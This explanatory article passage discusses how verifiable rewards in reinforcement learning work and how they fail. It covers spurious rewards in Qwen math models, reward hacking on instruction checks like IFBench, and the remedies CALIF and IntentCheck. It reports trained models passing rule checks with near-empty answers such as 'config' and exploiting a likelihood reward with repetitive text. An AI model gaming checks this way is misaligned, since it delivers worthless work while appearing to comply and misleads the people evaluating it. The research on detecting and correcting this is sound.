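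The random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. One reason may be a behavior specific to Qwen's mathematics models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were right much more often than the others. Training raised the share to around 90 percent or more with every reward in the table, although it later fell when the reward was based on true answers. When Shao and colleagues changed the format reward to exclude responses containing Python, the gain disappeared.

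"Spurious Rewards" attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Xin and colleagues still reached an average of 55.0 with clipping switched off, so their result needs another explanation.

Another possibility is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards mainly to this, and found that only correct rewards helped consistently on a new, uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Memorisation probably inflated some of the scores above, but it can't explain all of the gains. On three sets of problems that Qwen is unlikely to have been trained on, the format and length reward raised the 7B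 model's average from 5.2 to 18.8 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when the reward was based on true answers. The format and length reward also worked on the models from other families.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the same OLMo model, one saved slightly later in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Since the data and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the starting model. Results varied widely between runs, so random rewards are a poor way to train a model, but the experiment supports the view that the gains depend on what a model can already nearly do.

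### What the reward can't distinguish

None of these explanations requires the reward to depend on whether an answer is right. A format reward can improve a model's average accuracy and still be almost useless for judging a single response. After training on format alone, 72.8 percent of answers with a valid format were right, compared with 70.1 percent of all answers.

Suppose the shop trains its model on the format and length checks, and the model writes eight records for the kettle complaint. Six give the order date as 9 February and two give it as 3 February. If all eight pass, they get the same reward, so the training doesn't favor the right date. Training would improve the dates only if records with the right date passed more often, for example because the model tended to get the date, format and length right when it reasoned carefully.

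The shop might even end up worse off, because the constant record from the previous section, with the summary "Customer sent a complaint.", also gets full marks for every complaint. Whether training leads a model to such a record depends on how often the model produces something like it before training, and on whether it is an easier way to pass than doing the task.

### Near-empty answers that pass

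When a benchmark combines a request with a rule about the output, saying very little is often the easiest way to pass. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used IFBench, whose programs check whether the output follows the rule but don't check the answer to the request. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing the intended task better.

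Researchers asked frontier models the same questions with and without an added rule, and had three strong language models rate the answers from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation to one request and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 for quality but got full credit on IFBench. Frontier models that satisfied more of the rules tended to give worse answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, measures how well they follow instructions using only the IFBench pass rate, so such a ranking can favour a model that gives worse answers.

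Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a difficult rule leaves fewer ways to write a good answer. But a rule about five numbers doesn't prevent a model from explaining something.

Training a model to pass such checks appears to make its answers worse. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models and found that, in every pair, the version saved after reinforcement learning satisfied more rules but gave worse answers than the version saved before it. That training included other tasks, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the checks caused the decline. They therefore trained three small models with the checks as the only reward, and trained two of these both with and without reasoning. On average, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

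When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model returned the four words, each after a "!?!?", with no definitions. Another prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained model passed with a good explanation, while the trained model passed by replying only "config".

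Among prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. This drop is easy to overlook because the pass rate on those prompts doesn't change. Where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points.

The contrast with the mathematics experiment is partly due to length. The length reward in that experiment discouraged very short responses, and most of the models already had a lot of mathematical ability for training to bring out. Many IFBench rules are easier to satisfy with fewer words, and one model's average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens during training.

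The shortcut can also spread to tasks outside the training. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on instruction checks and then tested them on competition mathematics. The models increasingly answered immediately instead of working through the problem, and became less likely to find a right answer even in 32 attempts. Experiments that controlled how the response began suggest that the opening was a cause, so the models had probably not lost the underlying ability. Each configuration had only one training run. If the shop trained a general-purpose model on its checks, it would also need to test the model's other uses.

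### A bonus for likely answers

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF, which adds a bonus based on how probable a response is as an answer to the request alone. Let x be the request, c the added rule and y the response. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so a good response should score highly on the other two. The checks cover the first, whether the response satisfies the rule, but ignore the second, p(y | x), which is how likely the response would be without the rule. This probability is very low when the response to a request for an explanation is the single word "config".

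CALIF uses a frozen copy of the original model to measure this. It takes the average log-probability of the response's tokens, given only the request. A value nearer to zero means a more predictable response. Before training, the original model also writes one answer with the rule and one without, and their values become the lower and upper bounds. Suppose these are −1.5 and −0.9, and a response has passed every check:

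| Average log-probability | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | 1.0 | The response fits the request poorly, so it gets no bonus |
| −1.2 | 1.1 | The response is within the bounds |
| −0.4 | 0 | The response is suspiciously predictable |

The bonus is small, but if all the responses in a group pass the checks and none exceeds the upper bound, their rewards differ only in the bonus.

The upper bound is necessary because models can exploit a likelihood reward too. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

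| Training reward | IFBench prompts passed | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks, with more reward for higher likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checks, with CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Rewarding likelihood without a limit produced long, repetitive responses, because repeated text is easy to predict. Removing only the upper bound from CALIF lowered quality to 3.51, and removing only the lower bound lowered it to 2.16.

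CALIF raised the share of prompts passed from 27.0 to 34.6 percent, averaged over five model settings, and kept quality at 4.59. It also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, while training on the checks alone did so in 14. A more common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When that penalty was strong enough to preserve quality in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of prompts passed rose by less than one percentage point.

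CALIF's main drawback is that it gives up more than half of the gain in passes, although many of those passes were worthless. It needs no second model, but the developer has to generate two answers per prompt in advance and run up to one extra calculation with the original model for each response. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and another language model judged the quality, so it is too early to assume that frontier models would show the same results.

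In the shop example, CALIF would discourage the constant record, since "Customer sent a complaint." is an unlikely summary of a complaint about a cracked kettle. But CALIF might not correct the date. The likelihood comes from the original model, and if that model tends to confuse order and delivery dates, it may assign a higher probability to 9 February than to 3 February. The record with the wrong date could then get the bonus.

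### A check of what the user wanted

A second remedy is to ask another model whether the response does what the user wanted. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, give the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that checks only the brackets accepts the reply "<<title>>", which contains no actual title. Their system adds a step called IntentCheck, in which a language model works out the purpose of the instruction and judges whether the response fulfils it. A response gets a reward of 1 if it passes this check and all the others, and 0 otherwise.

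To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote separate trap instructions, called trip wires, that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a word to reach a count. The hack rate is the share of traps on which the response uses at least one expected shortcut. They report that IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. In a run that used scripts and no language model judge for the reward, the rate peaked at 65.74 percent.

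The trip wires never affect the reward, so training doesn't specifically push the model to avoid them. But they catch only shortcuts that someone has thought of, so the true rate of reward hacking could be higher than the measured rate.

The full system, which also selects training instructions of suitable difficulty, raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7 percent. Without IntentCheck, the score reached about 90 percent, but the hack rate was high, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen the worse model.

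On another benchmark, FollowBench, the same model improved from 60.7 to 73.3 percent on format instructions but fell from 57.6 to 48.8 percent on content instructions. The drop may be partly chance, because the content set is small and a 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on it. Still, passing an intent check during training didn't guarantee better content.

IntentCheck takes more compute than the likelihood bonus because the judge has to read every response. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took eight GPUs for about 35 hours, and the judges ran on another eight. The method also needs a capable judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of the 32-billion-parameter one, training still reduced reward hacking, but the model's average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 percent before training to 64.7 percent.

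Yoon and colleagues compared their bonus with one from a language model judge, on two models. Training with the stronger of their two judges produced slightly better answers (5.43 against 5.23 on one model, 5.32 against 4.95 on the other), while training with CALIF produced answers that satisfied more of the rules. The judge's advantage in quality may be overstated, because it used the same instructions in training as in the final evaluation.

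An intent check suits the shop better because the judge can compare the record with the complaint. But if the judge also confuses the two dates, training will reward the mistake. The shop should therefore set aside some hand-checked records and use them only to test the trained model. If the pass rate rises but the model doesn't get a larger share of the order dates right on those records, the training has improved only the format.
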